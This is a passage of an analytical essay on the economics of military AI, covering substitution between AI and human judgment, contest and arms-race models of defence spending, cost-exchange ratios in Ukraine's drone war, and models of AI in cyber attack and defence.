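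The ceiling also appears in models with many tasks. In a model by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, described in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), automation leads to explosive growth only if it removes every "weak link", a task that holds back everything else. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that when tasks are strong complements, a planner should at first put more capital than a market would into tasks with little data, because this speeds up data collection where data is scarcest. Armed forces have little data on combat against a capable enemy, so the result might favour spending on realistic exercises over another logistics system.

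### Equipment in place of soldiers

Economists do not seem to have estimated the elasticity between AI and military judgment. The nearest evidence concerns an older change, in which armies replaced soldiers with equipment.

The economist Jonathan Adams has modelled that change over a thousand years. In European countries, the share of the population serving as soldiers rose for about nine centuries and fell during the last one. Adams explains both trends with rising income. A poor country needs most of its people to farm, so it can spare few for war. As it grows richer, it can feed a larger army. Later, its workers become so productive that each soldier costs a lot in lost output. Weapons become cheap by comparison, so the state buys weapons instead.

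This last step requires an elasticity above 1. Adams infers the value from data on up to 146 countries between 1816 and 2007. When income per head rises by 1%, the ratio of military spending per soldier to income per head rises by roughly 0.14%, and by rather more in countries at war. In the model, these figures imply an elasticity between 1.15 and 1.24. But the soldier counts exclude contracted support staff, so part of the apparent shift to equipment may be a shift to contractors.

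As productivity grows without limit in this model, the share of people in the army tends towards zero, but military spending does not. Two equal countries each spend half of the share of output they can fight over, or half of their income if everything is at stake, as in the guns-and-butter model with m = 1. The data on this point are mixed, and real defence burdens are far lower.

Adams finds lower spending when the countries interact repeatedly and each threatens to arm as heavily as it can if the other breaks a truce. Faster growth then reduces spending in the long run, because a country that breaks the truce has more to lose later. With enough growth or patience, the countries can avoid war altogether. AI might raise growth, but the calculation assumes both countries grow at the same rate. A state that expected only its rival to benefit would have less reason to keep the truce.

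Torres and Ordonez (2020), in *The production of national defense and the macroeconomy*, model the United States economy as two sectors, one producing civilian goods and the other defence. The defence sector combines military personnel with military capital, meaning equipment and buildings, using the same kind of formula as above. Their headline elasticity, 0.56, measures how readily people accept civilian consumption in place of security. They report a separate elasticity between military personnel and military capital, which is 1.98 in the text, although the parameter in the accompanying table implies 1.84.

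Torres and Ordonez chose both elasticities to make their equations reproduce a few facts about the American economy, such as military investment of 0.95% of output. Because they did not estimate the values from an army's response to a change in prices, they have no margin of error to report. They expect automation and AI to lead to further replacement of soldiers.

If equipment and soldiers each take half of the budget and equipment becomes ten times cheaper relative to soldiers, equipment's share rises to 61% with an elasticity of 1.2 and to about 90% with an elasticity of 1.98. Civilian estimates imply that this share would fall instead. *Cheaper AI, More Informality* (2026) cites work by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval that puts the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States at 0.5 to 0.7, which would cut equipment's share to between 24% and 33%. The paper cautions that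 this estimate is for traditional capital, not AI. The military figures have the same limitation, since a machine gun's ability to do the work of ten riflemen is little evidence of whether software can do the work of a staff officer.

Torres and Ordonez also show that the effects of a new technology depend on where it enters the model. AI could plausibly make the whole defence sector more productive, as better doctrine would, or only improve new equipment. If the whole sector becomes more productive, the United States gets more defence from fewer soldiers and less investment in equipment. If only new equipment improves, the country invests more in equipment but still employs fewer soldiers.

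The fall in spending in the first case depends on the low elasticity of 0.56. When security becomes cheaper, people want only a little more of it and use most of the savings elsewhere. But Torres and Ordonez mention an earlier British estimate of 4.87, and with an elasticity that high, cheaper security would tend to raise spending. Their model also has no rival who could buy the same technology.

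### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides decision-making into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction fills in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a tank. Judgment determines what each possible outcome is worth. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper, and when a good becomes cheaper, its complements become more valuable. Cheaper bread, for example, raises the demand for butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that AI makes good data and human judgment, which complement prediction, more important in war.

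A simple example shows why prediction and judgment go together. A radar operator meets two kinds of aircraft equally often. Shooting down the hostile kind is worth 10, shooting down the other is worth −20, and holding fire is worth 0. An operator with only judgment knows these values but can't tell the aircraft apart, and holds fire because firing would lose 5 on average. An operator with only prediction can tell the aircraft apart but doesn't know which kind is hostile, and so also holds fire. An operator with both can fire only at the hostile kind, and gains 5 per aircraft on average.

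Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Prediction Judgment and Complexity*, model a choice between a safe action and a risky one, in which working out what the risky action would bring takes effort. They find that prediction and judgment are complements only as long as judgment is not too difficult. If it takes too much effort, a decision-maker may choose the safe action however good the predictions are. This limit makes the argument harder to apply to war, where judgment is often very difficult, as Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves stress.

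They don't claim that every military task needs fresh judgment. Their answer depends on the data and on how clearly someone can define the goal:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goal** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon picks the wrong target |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

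An economist would need a different elasticity for each of these four cases, and might have to change them as the technology improves. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and economic growth, uses a single constant number to describe how AI and human labour combine, although its documentation notes that the real patterns are probably much richer and change over time.

Human judgment can become more valuable without leading a military to employ more people. In the worked example with an elasticity of 2, one more unit of human judgment (H) adds 0.46 to force before the increase in AI and 0.90 afterwards, about twice as much. Yet if AI also becomes ten times cheaper, people's share of the best budget is only 9%.

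Goldfarb and Lindsay also accept that if a commander can say in advance exactly when to act, machines can apply that one judgment thousands of times, and decisions move to the top of the organisation. If every case differs, people further down have to decide, and even a corporal needs to understand the politics and be able to repair the software. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the second situation to be more common in war. Earlier automation gives this some support, because guided weapons let armed forces do more with fewer units but required more complex command and larger headquarters.

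### Mass, deception and command

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) at the American think tank RAND examine how AI could affect four contests in war: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. They suggest that the US military use AI in ways that take advantage of mass, deception, cyber resilience and mission command, in which senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to reach them.

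The case for mass uses Lanchester's square law, which models battles of attrition. Under this law, a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units, because a larger force shoots more and spreads the enemy's fire more thinly. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* illustrates the RAND analysis with 300 excellent aircraft against 950 simpler ones. If each excellent aircraft is nine times as lethal as a simpler one, the excellent force has a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and loses to the simpler force, which has a strength of 950², or 902,500.

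Under this law, a side can overcome nine times the quality with just over three times the numbers, so the simpler aircraft are the better buy if they cost less than a third as much. AI makes such prices more likely, since an aircraft without a pilot needs no ejection seat, life support or pilot training. A Chinese J-20 with a pilot would cost an estimated 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. The production function here is very different from the one in the worked example, where doubling every input doubles force. Under the square law, doubling the number of identical aircraft makes a force four times as strong.

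The square law assumes that units can find and aim at each other. Lanchester's linear law covers fire at targets that nobody can locate, and it defines strength as quality multiplied by number. Under this law, the 300 aircraft have a strength of 2,700 against 950 and win easily. The argument for mass therefore depends on whether units can find their targets, and the RAND researchers think AI could make forces much harder to find. It could direct swarms of decoys, generate false radio traffic and time troop movements for when no satellite is overhead.

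They support this with a computer science result that combining data from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because good approximate answers to NP-hard problems are often easy to find. More practically, even a very capable AI cannot analyse information it doesn't have.

They reach a similar conclusion about command. Mission command survives because a unit at the front and its headquarters each know things the other doesn't. AI can make both cleverer without removing this difference in knowledge. In cyber conflict, they think AI may favour the defence by helping programmers write code with fewer flaws, although attackers could also target the AI systems that protect a network.

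ScienceBlog also reports their view that using AI well will be as much an organisational problem as a technological one. Others agree. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, calls the American gap in adapting to military AI institutional rather than technological, and Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, identifies eight bottlenecks in a case study of autonomous drones. Gross adds the economic explanation that decades as the dominant military power gave the United States less incentive to overturn methods that were working. In the worked example, problems like these keep H low and, with an elasticity of 0.5, would waste most of a large purchase of AI.

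### Lindsay's objection

Jon Lindsay, Goldfarb's co-author, doubts that economists should describe armed forces this way. "Military power is not a simple production function," he writes in *The More Dismal Science* (2024). He criticises what he calls the input theory of military AI, which assumes that better data, chips and algorithms lead fairly directly to more military power. Scharre's four resources go a little further by including talent and institutions, but Lindsay thinks analysts tend to treat these as supplements.

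Part of his case is that gunpowder and aircraft needed new doctrine and new industries, and not every country managed the change. A richer production function can include this reorganisation. H already does so crudely, and newer models do so more precisely. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) includes the cost of each hand-off between workers, so the benefit of AI depends on the order of tasks as well as on how many AI can do. For example, if AI does the first, third and fifth steps of a five-step intelligence report, people and machines must hand the work over four times. If it does the first three, they hand it over once.

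The enemy's choices are harder to include in the formula. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect an adversary to respond to good predictions by changing the problem, for instance with new tactics or poisoned data. In Ukraine, for example, most drones still needed a radio link to a pilot when Scharre visited in 2024, so both sides jammed the links. An economist can represent jamming as a cut in A. If it takes A from 10 back to 1, force falls by 45% with an elasticity of 0.5, but by 82% with perfect substitution. An army that had dismissed people to pay for its AI would be weaker than before it bought any. But if the formula includes the enemy's choices, the economist has a game between two sides, and a side's force no longer depends only on its own inputs.

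Even a well-designed production function needs parameter estimates, and few estimates from one war remain valid in the next. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) discusses the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. The programme's software would have had to tell missiles from decoys whose characteristics nobody could know for certain before the battle, and nobody could test it in realistic conditions. Parnas pointed out that programmers had corrected military software in the field during the Vietnam War but would have no chance to do so in a nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes. An economist could write down a production function for missile defence, but would learn its parameters too late to use them.

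Lindsay's best-known examples are the wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, which the United States failed to win decisively despite its enormous military strength. They show that force does not guarantee victory, but force can still have a production function. A contest model can allow for such outcomes by letting the weaker side value the prize more, but it can't explain why that side cares so much or how long its people will accept losses. For Lindsay, the highest form of judgment in national security is deciding what is worth killing and dying for. That decision concerns the goal, which every production function takes as given. His analysis of AI and bargaining also falls outside the production function, because bargaining depends on costs and uncertainty as well as power.

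So Lindsay's objection holds against a formula that contains only technical inputs. Economists can answer much of it by adding organisation, delays and a responsive enemy to the formula, but they would still have to take the aims of a war from outside the model, and many of their parameters would be guesses.

### Can AI supply the judgment?

Lindsay wrote in 2023 that judgment remains "a consummately human task". A weather program can forecast rain, but it can't decide whether you should take an umbrella, because that depends on how much you mind getting wet. The example is weaker now that an AI assistant can ask about your preferences, or infer them from what you did last time, and advise you sensibly.

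*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* also compares war with eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning, taken from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. One is that the task should not require long chains of reasoning or common sense. Current language models handle both far better than the systems of 2023, so that condition rules out much less than it did. Several other conditions are hard to meet because of the nature of war, which better models do not change. Goals are often unclear, and the enemy keeps changing its methods.

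Military use has also moved beyond plain prediction. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), the US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran, and AI tools helped prioritise targets and plan strikes. The article predicts that AI agents, which act as well as advise, will come next in areas such as logistics, maintenance and cyber operations. Deciding which targets matter most is partly judgment in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense. People presumably set the criteria, but a capable system can fill in a lot that they leave open.

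People's work may increasingly consist of checking what AI produces. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats human verification as the final weak link, limiting the whole process even if AI does 99% of the work. Reviewing 13,000 targets for an hour each would take one person more than six years of full-time work. An army could hire more reviewers, spend less time on each target, or trust the system and stop checking most of them. How far AI substitutes for people therefore depends partly on how many mistakes the army is willing to accept, though it may not find out how many it has let through.

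Organisation would still matter even if AI took over most of the judgment. The RAND argument for mission command depends on who has which information, so it would still apply if software ran both the headquarters and the unit at the front. Economists who use a single variable, H, for both judgment and organisation may soon have to split it.

In the worked example, AI that could supply more of the judgment would change r but not A. If the elasticity rose from 0.5 to 2, a state with 10 units of AI would increase its force from 1.82 to 4.33 without buying more chips. Its rivals could not detect the change by counting its data centres.

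## When does military AI raise defence spending, and when does it lower it?

Suppose AI does make a state's forces more effective, whether through more chips or better software. The state might then spend less, because it gets more from each dollar, or more, because its rival has caught up. The ratio contest gives a first answer. In it, each side spends mVp(1 − p), and the first side's chance of winning, p, depends only on the two sides' relative effectiveness. With a prize V of 100, decisiveness m of 1 and equal sides, each spends 25. AI could change this in four ways:

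| Effect of AI | Each side spends | Arms each side buys | First side's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Both sides become twice as effective | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| The first side becomes four times as effective | 16 | 16 | 80% |
| Decisiveness rises from 1 to 1.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 50% |
| Arms cost half as much for both | 25 | 50 | 50% |

When both sides become equally more effective, the odds stay even. An extra unit of effort raises the chance of winning by as much as before, so neither side changes its budget.

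When one of two equal sides gains a fourfold advantage, each side's spending falls from 25 to 16. The leader now wins 80% of the time and has little left to gain, while the laggard gets little from each extra unit it spends against a much stronger opponent. After paying for its arms, the leader expects a net payoff of 64 and the laggard 4, compared with 25 each when they were equal. If AI instead helped a laggard close a fourfold gap, each side's spending would rise from 16 to 25.

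Higher decisiveness makes a small advantage worth more, so both sides spend more. Each side still wins half the time, but each side's expected net gain falls from 25 to 12.5.

Spending does not change when arms become cheaper for both sides. If a unit of arms costs w, each side maximises Vp − wg, so it buys arms until wg = mVp(1 − p). Its total spending, wg, therefore depends on the price only through p, its chance of winning. When the price halves for both sides, each buys twice as many arms for the same money, and p stays the same. When the price halves for only one side, the effect at m = 1 is the same as doubling that side's effectiveness, and each side spends about 22.

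AI would probably do several of these things at once. A 20% rise in decisiveness is enough to cancel the saving from a lead of 2.4 to 1. When both are larger, the formula can fail. With a fourfold lead and m = 1.5, it gives spending of 24 each, but the laggard's 20% chance of winning 100 is worth only 20. The laggard would do better to buy nothing, so these budgets are not an equilibrium. At that lead, the formula works only if m is at most 1.25.

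*Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (Betto and Thomas, 2023) analyses the extreme case, in which the side with more effort always wins. Neither side can settle on a fixed budget, because its rival would spend slightly more and win the whole prize, so each chooses its spending at random. With a prize of V = 100 and equal costs, each side spends 50 on average, and their combined average spending equals the value of the prize. If one side's arms then become half as expensive, average spending falls to 25 each. This is a 50% reduction, compared with 11% for the same cost advantage when m = 1.

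### When only part of the economy is at stake

Real states spend far less on arms than the half of their resources that the guns-and-butter model predicts for equal rivals at m = 1. One reason may be that a conqueror could seize only a small part of what its victim produces. *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2021) builds this limit into a model with m = 1, which is easy to extend to other values of m.

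Suppose two equal states each have resources R, put G into arms and turn the rest into butter. Each keeps a fraction 1 − c of its butter whatever happens. The remaining fraction c of each state's butter goes into a pool, which the winner takes.

One more unit of arms costs a state one unit of butter. It would have kept 1 − c of that unit for certain and had an even chance of keeping the other c, so the expected cost is 1 − c/2. The benefit is a better chance of winning the pool. The pool contains 2c(R − G), and between equal sides the chance of winning rises at the rate m/(4G), so the benefit is cm(R − G)/(2G). Setting the cost equal to the benefit and multiplying by 2G gives:

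(2 − c)G = cm(R − G)

G/R = cm/(2 − c + cm)

If a winner can seize a share c = 5% of output, each state spends 2.5% of its resources on arms at m = 1 and 3.7% at m = 1.5. These spending levels look realistic, but the 5% is invented. When c is small, military spending is almost proportional to it, so the prediction depends heavily on a number nobody has measured. AI could raise or lower c. An economy that relies on millions of skilled people is hard to seize, but AI might make it easier to capture or rob if production came to rely on a few data centres and trained models instead.

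Now suppose AI doubles civilian productivity in both states. Each unit of resources produces twice as much butter, so every term in the calculation doubles and the best share for arms stays the same. With economies of 1,000 each, c = 0.05 and m = 1, each state spent 25. With economies of 2,000 each, it spends 50, and the defence burden is still 2.5%. If AI has made only civilian work more productive, that 50 buys the same number of weapons as before, because each weapon now costs twice as much in lost butter. If AI has made arms factories twice as productive too, it buys twice as many. (Adams's result that growth can lower spending comes from repeated dealings between states, which this model leaves out.)

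Growth in one state alone has a different effect. If the first state can make twice as much of everything and the second state's economy has not changed, each spends 37.5. The burden falls to 1.9% in the richer state and rises to 3.75% in the poorer one. If AI makes the first state better only at civilian work, that state gives up twice as much butter for each weapon as its rival does. It buys about half as many weapons as its rival and wins the pool only 34% of the time. Garfinkel and Skaperdas stress that a side's power can fall as its productivity rises, as it does here.

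In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model, damage that hits all output equally does not affect how much warring states arm, because it lowers the cost and the benefit of arms in proportion. Damage to only the disputed output reduces arming. If war destroys half of that output, the share spent on arms falls from 2.5% to 1.3%. More precise weapons that left the disputed output intact would raise the share again.

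Equal states in this model can also remain unarmed if each expects the other to do so and war is destructive enough. With c = 0.05, attacking an unarmed neighbour would gain a state an extra 5% of its output. The attack is no longer worthwhile once war destroys about 4.8% of everything. A small fall in the destructiveness of war could therefore end an unarmed peace and raise spending from zero to 2.5%.

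All these models treat arms as a pure cost to the economy. *The Economics of War* (2026) instead assumes that moderate military spending raises civilian productivity through research, and that this benefit disappears as spending grows. Arms would then reduce civilian consumption by less than they seem to, and states would buy more of them. The parameters were chosen to express this idea, so the paper does not test whether military research has that effect.

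### Does AI make states react more strongly?

In Richardson's model with fatigue a = 1 and grievance g = 10, each side's arms settle at 10/(1 − k), where k is the reaction coefficient. Each side has 20 units of arms when k is 0.5 and 50 when k is 0.8, and there is no stable level at k = 1. If AI raised k even modestly, it could have a larger effect than anything in the table for the ratio contest.

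AI would not necessarily raise k. A state might react more strongly to each rival drone if better software made the drone more dangerous. But a state can't react to software it can't see, and may arm on general suspicion instead. That would raise g rather than k, which is much less explosive. With k = 0.5, for example, raising g from 10 to 16 takes each side from 20 units of arms to 32. Or AI might simply speed up planning and procurement. If that raises k, a and g in the same proportion, the states reach the same level of arms sooner.

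A shorter delay is then enough to make the race unstable. With a = 1, the longest delay that keeps it stable is about 12.6 months at k = 0.5 and 10.5 months at k = 0.8. Longer delays can lead to what Faria and Martynyuk call a "chronic arms race", in which arming rises and falls indefinitely.

A state that chooses its best response does not have a constant k. In the ratio contest with V = 100, m = 1 and equal effectiveness, the best reply to a rival with h units of arms is 10√h − h. If the rival goes from 9 to 16 units, the state goes from 21 to 24. If the rival goes from 36 to 64, the state cuts its own arms from 24 to 16, because keeping up has become too expensive. The reaction turns from positive to negative when the rival has 25 units, so the race can't escalate without limit. Richardson's explosive result depends on states continuing to match each other whatever the cost.

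In their drone war, Russia and Ukraine each appear to react strongly to the other. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukraine was shooting down just over half of Russia's new jet-powered drones, and that Russia planned to spend $12 billion on such drones and similar weapons in 2027. The spending figure comes from Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, who cited internal Russian documents. Russia might have planned the spending anyway, and two states already at war may react very differently from two at peace.

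### The price of stopping a weapon

Military planners often compare spending on attack and defence with a cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount one side must spend to neutralise a weapon divided by the amount the other side spends to add it. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the example of a $1 million missile that takes a $10 million interceptor to stop, a ratio of 10 to 1 at which the attacker can bankrupt the defender.

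Pimpale argues that a large lead in AI could reverse the ratio, because AI would do most of the design, testing and paperwork that makes military hardware expensive. In the example, the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. But the article's forecast for the mid-2030s is only a tenfold fall, which would make the interceptor cost the same as the missile.

Even a tenfold fall in costs looks hard to justify from Pimpale's evidence. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28–48% of spending and administration another 21–22%. If AI did all of this work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production, where Pimpale expects cheaper engineering and components to help. For example, a star tracker, which satellites use to work out which way they are pointing,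 can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

Ukraine's air defences show how quickly a cost-exchange ratio can change. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that a Russian Shahed attack drone costs about $35,000. A Patriot interceptor costs over $3 million, a ratio of roughly 85 to 1 against the defender, according to Air Force Times. But Ukraine now also uses small interceptor drones such as the Sting, which costs about $2,500 according to Just Security. If one Sting stops one Shahed, the ratio is 14 to 1 in the defender's favour. Ukraine's air force says interceptor drones account for a third of the Russian aerial targets it destroys.

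Russia's jet-powered drones changed the costs again. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000*, reports that shooting one down costs from $2,000 to $4 million, depending on the weapon. Meduza (2026), in *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones*, points out that the new drones are also more expensive to build, so they lack the main advantage of the old ones, and concludes that the contest is draining both countries' budgets.

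These figures are evidence about cheap weapons more than about AI. CSIS links the growth in Shahed production to Chinese components, foreign labour and simpler engines. It could not calculate a true cost-exchange ratio because the data did not show how Ukraine stopped each drone, and heavy machine guns and false navigation signals cost far less than missiles. Instead, it calculated Russia's cost per target hit. In data up to December 2024, about 90% of Shaheds failed to reach their targets, so each hit cost about $350,000, compared with around $1 million for Russia's most cost-effective missile.

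Peter Mitchell, a US Army air defence officer writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that an interceptor's cost should be compared with the loss it prevents, not with the cost of the weapon it destroys. By that measure, a $4 million interceptor is cheap if it saves a $2.5 billion destroyer. This is the right way to decide whether to fire, but the cost-exchange ratio helps to determine how long the defender can keep firing. A defender can make the right decision every time and still run out of money or missiles. Just Security reports that Ukraine used about 700 advanced Patriot interceptors in four winter months, while their manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, made about 600 in a year.

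A better cost ratio for the defender can raise or lower spending. In the ratio contest with m = 1, a side that pays ten times as much as its rival for the same effect wins 9% of the time, and each side spends 8.3. If AI removes that disadvantage, each side spends 25. If AI then gives the previously disadvantaged side a tenfold advantage, spending falls back to 8.3. Under Pimpale's reversal, spending would therefore rise and then fall, peaking where attack and defence cost the same.

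### Keeping the peace and fighting a war

Many scholars expect defence spending to rise when attack gets easier. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, traces this view to the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that states compete harder for security when attack is cheaper and more effective. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019) applies the argument to AI: arms races and war become more likely if AI favours attack, while AI may be stabilising if it favours defence.

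*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) extends Fearon's model of arming under anarchy. It finds that easier attack raises spending in peacetime, because each state needs more arms to deter the other. In wartime, spending is highest when attackers and defenders have equal chances, and it falls as the advantage moves in either direction. When attack is very easy, attacking first matters more than having a slightly bigger army.

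The ratio contest can illustrate both halves. In this example, m = 1 and two states share a prize of 100 equally in peace. Each state must keep enough arms that its rival gains nothing by suddenly building the best possible attacking force. If they fight anyway, one attacks, the other defends, and both choose their arms as in an ordinary contest.

| Attacker's effectiveness relative to defender's | Arms each needs to keep the peace | Arms each buys in war |
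|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 2.4 | 16 |
| ½ | 5.6 | 22 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | No amount is enough | 22 |
| 4 | No amount is enough | 16 |

In the first row, a state facing 2.4 units of arms could build 21.4 units and win 69% of the time. Its expected payoff would be 69 − 21.4 = 47.6, the same as from sharing the prize and paying for 2.4 units of its own, so it has no reason to attack. As attack gets easier, the arms needed for deterrence rise more than tenfold. Past the point of equality, no level of arms deters attack, because the example assumes that fighting destroys nothing. If war were destructive, deterrence would still work a little beyond that point.

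AI that moved the offence-defence balance from ¼ to ½ would more than double spending between states at peace but raise it by only about 40% between states at war. Moving it from 1 to 4 would lower wartime spending. Bressler and colleagues assume that the winner eliminates the loser and never needs arms again. A state with other rivals would have to keep arming after winning, which weakens their case that easier attack can eventually save money. They also warn that governments have often overestimated how easy attack would be, as Austria-Hungary did when it invaded Serbia in 1914.

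It is unclear how AI will change the balance between offence and defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that defensive uses of AI may also speed up attacks, sometimes unpredictably. The balance is also difficult to measure. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the term can mean relative spending, damage, vulnerability to coercion or the incentive to attack, and a technology could improve one while worsening another.

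### When both sides have more of everything

In the ratio contest, a war between two armies of ten has the same odds as a war between two armies of a million, which is why cheaper arms left spending and the odds unchanged. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, show that the offense-defense balance can change even when both sides grow equally.

In their model of a ground invasion, increasing both sides' forces equally helps the attacker at first and the defender later. The front has ten places where the attacker might break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker concentrates its forces but can fit only one unit at each place, and each unit of defenders there stops two units of attackers. When each side has one unit, the defender has 0.1 units at every place, and 0.8 units of attackers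 break through. With three units on each side, 1.2 break through. With four, the number falls to 0.8, and with five, none break through, because the defender has enough forces at every place to stop a full unit of attackers.

Undiscovered software flaws follow the same pattern. Suppose a system has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find some at random. The attacker can use only those the defender misses. On average, the attacker has 1.6 usable flaws if each side finds two, 2.5 if each finds five, 1.6 again if each finds eight, and none if both find all ten. AI tools that find more flaws would therefore help attackers until defenders could find most of them. If both sides use similar tools and find the same flaws, defenders benefit sooner.

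The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that defenders fix what they find. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes the related point that results favouring defence hold only if organisations invest in it.

Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together produce this pattern. A fully defended point must withstand attack. The defender must eventually be able to cover every point. Until then, the attacker must be able to exploit the gaps. Finally, the attack must achieve something if, and only if, it succeeds at one or more points.

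Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its target, an average of one missile gets through when each side fires 10, and ten get through when each side fires 100. A ship cannot completely surround itself with interceptors, partly because they would get in each other's way, so growth on both sides always favours the attacker. Drone swarms are harder to classify. Defensive drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, so they might be able to fill the air around a target, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

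Cheap arms could therefore raise or lower defence spending. Doubling the number of drones on both sides might make attack easier, so states at peace would need larger budgets to deter each other. A further doubling might saturate the defences, making attack harder and reducing the budgets needed for deterrence. In the invasion model, going from three units each to five makes both countries safer from attack, although most economic models treat a joint build-up as pure waste.

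### The Adversarial Discount

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models investment in AI for cyber attack and defence. Attackers' AI has two effects in the model. It makes attacks more powerful, and it makes the defender's AI less effective, for example by finding ways around its detection system. The second effect gives the paper its title. The chance q that an attacker breaks into one part of a system, which Bono calls an attack surface, is:

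q = q₀h / (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds))

Here q₀ is the chance when neither side uses AI, and h is the factor by which AI strengthens the attack. d is the amount of defensive AI, δ is its effectiveness, and s measures how much useful information it has about threats. As the attacker invests, h rises and δ falls.

Suppose q₀ is 20% and δds is 3. If the attacker has no AI, the defender's investment cuts the chance of a break-in from 20% to 6%. AI that doubles the power of the attack raises the chance to 11%. If the same AI also halves the effectiveness of the defence, the chance rises to 17%, and the defender loses most of the benefit of the investment.

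When the defender spends more, the attacker at first spends more too, because a larger defence gives it more to undermine. Beyond some point the defence is so strong that the attacker cuts back, much as a side's best reply in the ratio contest eventually falls as its rival spends more.

Bono proves that the single-surface race has at most one equilibrium in which both sides invest, provided that the attacker's AI does not erode the defence too quickly. When there is only one equilibrium, the race settles there from any starting point if both sides adjust smoothly. The attacker may give up on AI if the erosion is slight, while both sides keep spending heavily if it is severe. Bono excludes exponential erosion, which can produce several equilibria. The result therefore depends partly on the shape of the erosion curve, which nobody has measured.

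The paper also defines an arms race ratio, which compares how much an extra unit of AI helps the attacker with how much it helps the defender. Before either side has invested, it is:

R₀ = αN^ρ / (δ₀s(1 + γ(N − 1)))

A value above 1 favours the attacker. The attacker gains from more potent AI (α) and usually from more attack surfaces (N). The defender gains from more effective AI (δ₀) and better information (s). The exponent ρ measures how far the defender's ability to process information is diluted as surfaces multiply, with 1 meaning full dilution. The parameter γ measures how much a warning on one surface helps to detect attacks on the others, from 0 for no help to 1 for full sharing.

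If the ratio is 0.5 for a system with one surface, it rises to 5 with ten surfaces and ρ = 1 when warnings are not shared. Full sharing lowers it to 0.5, and half sharing lowers it to about 0.9. Bono concludes that how a defender combines information matters more than how much AI it buys.

Full sharing greatly reduces the attacker's advantage from extra surfaces, but a larger system is still harder to protect, so Bono goes too far in describing the advantage as completely neutralised. The ratio compares the value of one more unit on each side and does not account for how many chances the attacker has. In the earlier example without attacker AI, full sharing keeps the chance of a break-in at 6% on each of ten surfaces, but the chance of at least one break-in is 45%, compared with 83% without sharing. The ratio also counts units of deployed AI, so a value below 1 does not mean that a dollar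 spent on defence achieves more than a dollar spent on attack.

Speed could matter as much as information. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that a small change in the relative speed of attack and defence has the same effect on the risk of a breach as an exponential change in the number of attacks. It does not settle which side AI will speed up more. Defenders have one advantage, since they can deliberately slow some things down, for instance by requiring a person to approve risky actions.

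Bono then argues, without a formal proof, that organisations spend too much on their own defences and too little on sharing information. An attacker who meets a strong defence may choose another victim, so part of the protection each defender buys comes from diverting attacks to others. Shared warnings help everyone, but each contributor gets only a small part of the benefit. The argument applies fairly well to allied states, except that a hostile government may want a particular target. Bono expects such an attacker to switch to simpler methods and keep trying.

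### Why the forecasts conflict

Predictions differ widely on how a large AI lead for one country affects military spending. The ratio contest predicts that going from equality to a tenfold advantage cuts each side's spending by two-thirds, from 25 to 8.3, while Pimpale predicts that military spending will rise.

The predictions differ partly because of timing. The ratio contest compares the settled situations before and after one side takes the lead, but not the transition between them. Pimpale's laggard sees the lead coming and tries to expand its arsenal while it still can. Spending could therefore rise for ten years, as Pimpale predicts, and then fall, as the ratio contest predicts.

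The prize in the contest also stays at 100 however large the lead becomes, but Pimpale is writing about a lead that could let one superpower destroy another's nuclear forces. A state that expects to lose its deterrent has much more at stake than before. If both sides' stakes tripled, each side would again spend about 25 despite the tenfold advantage.

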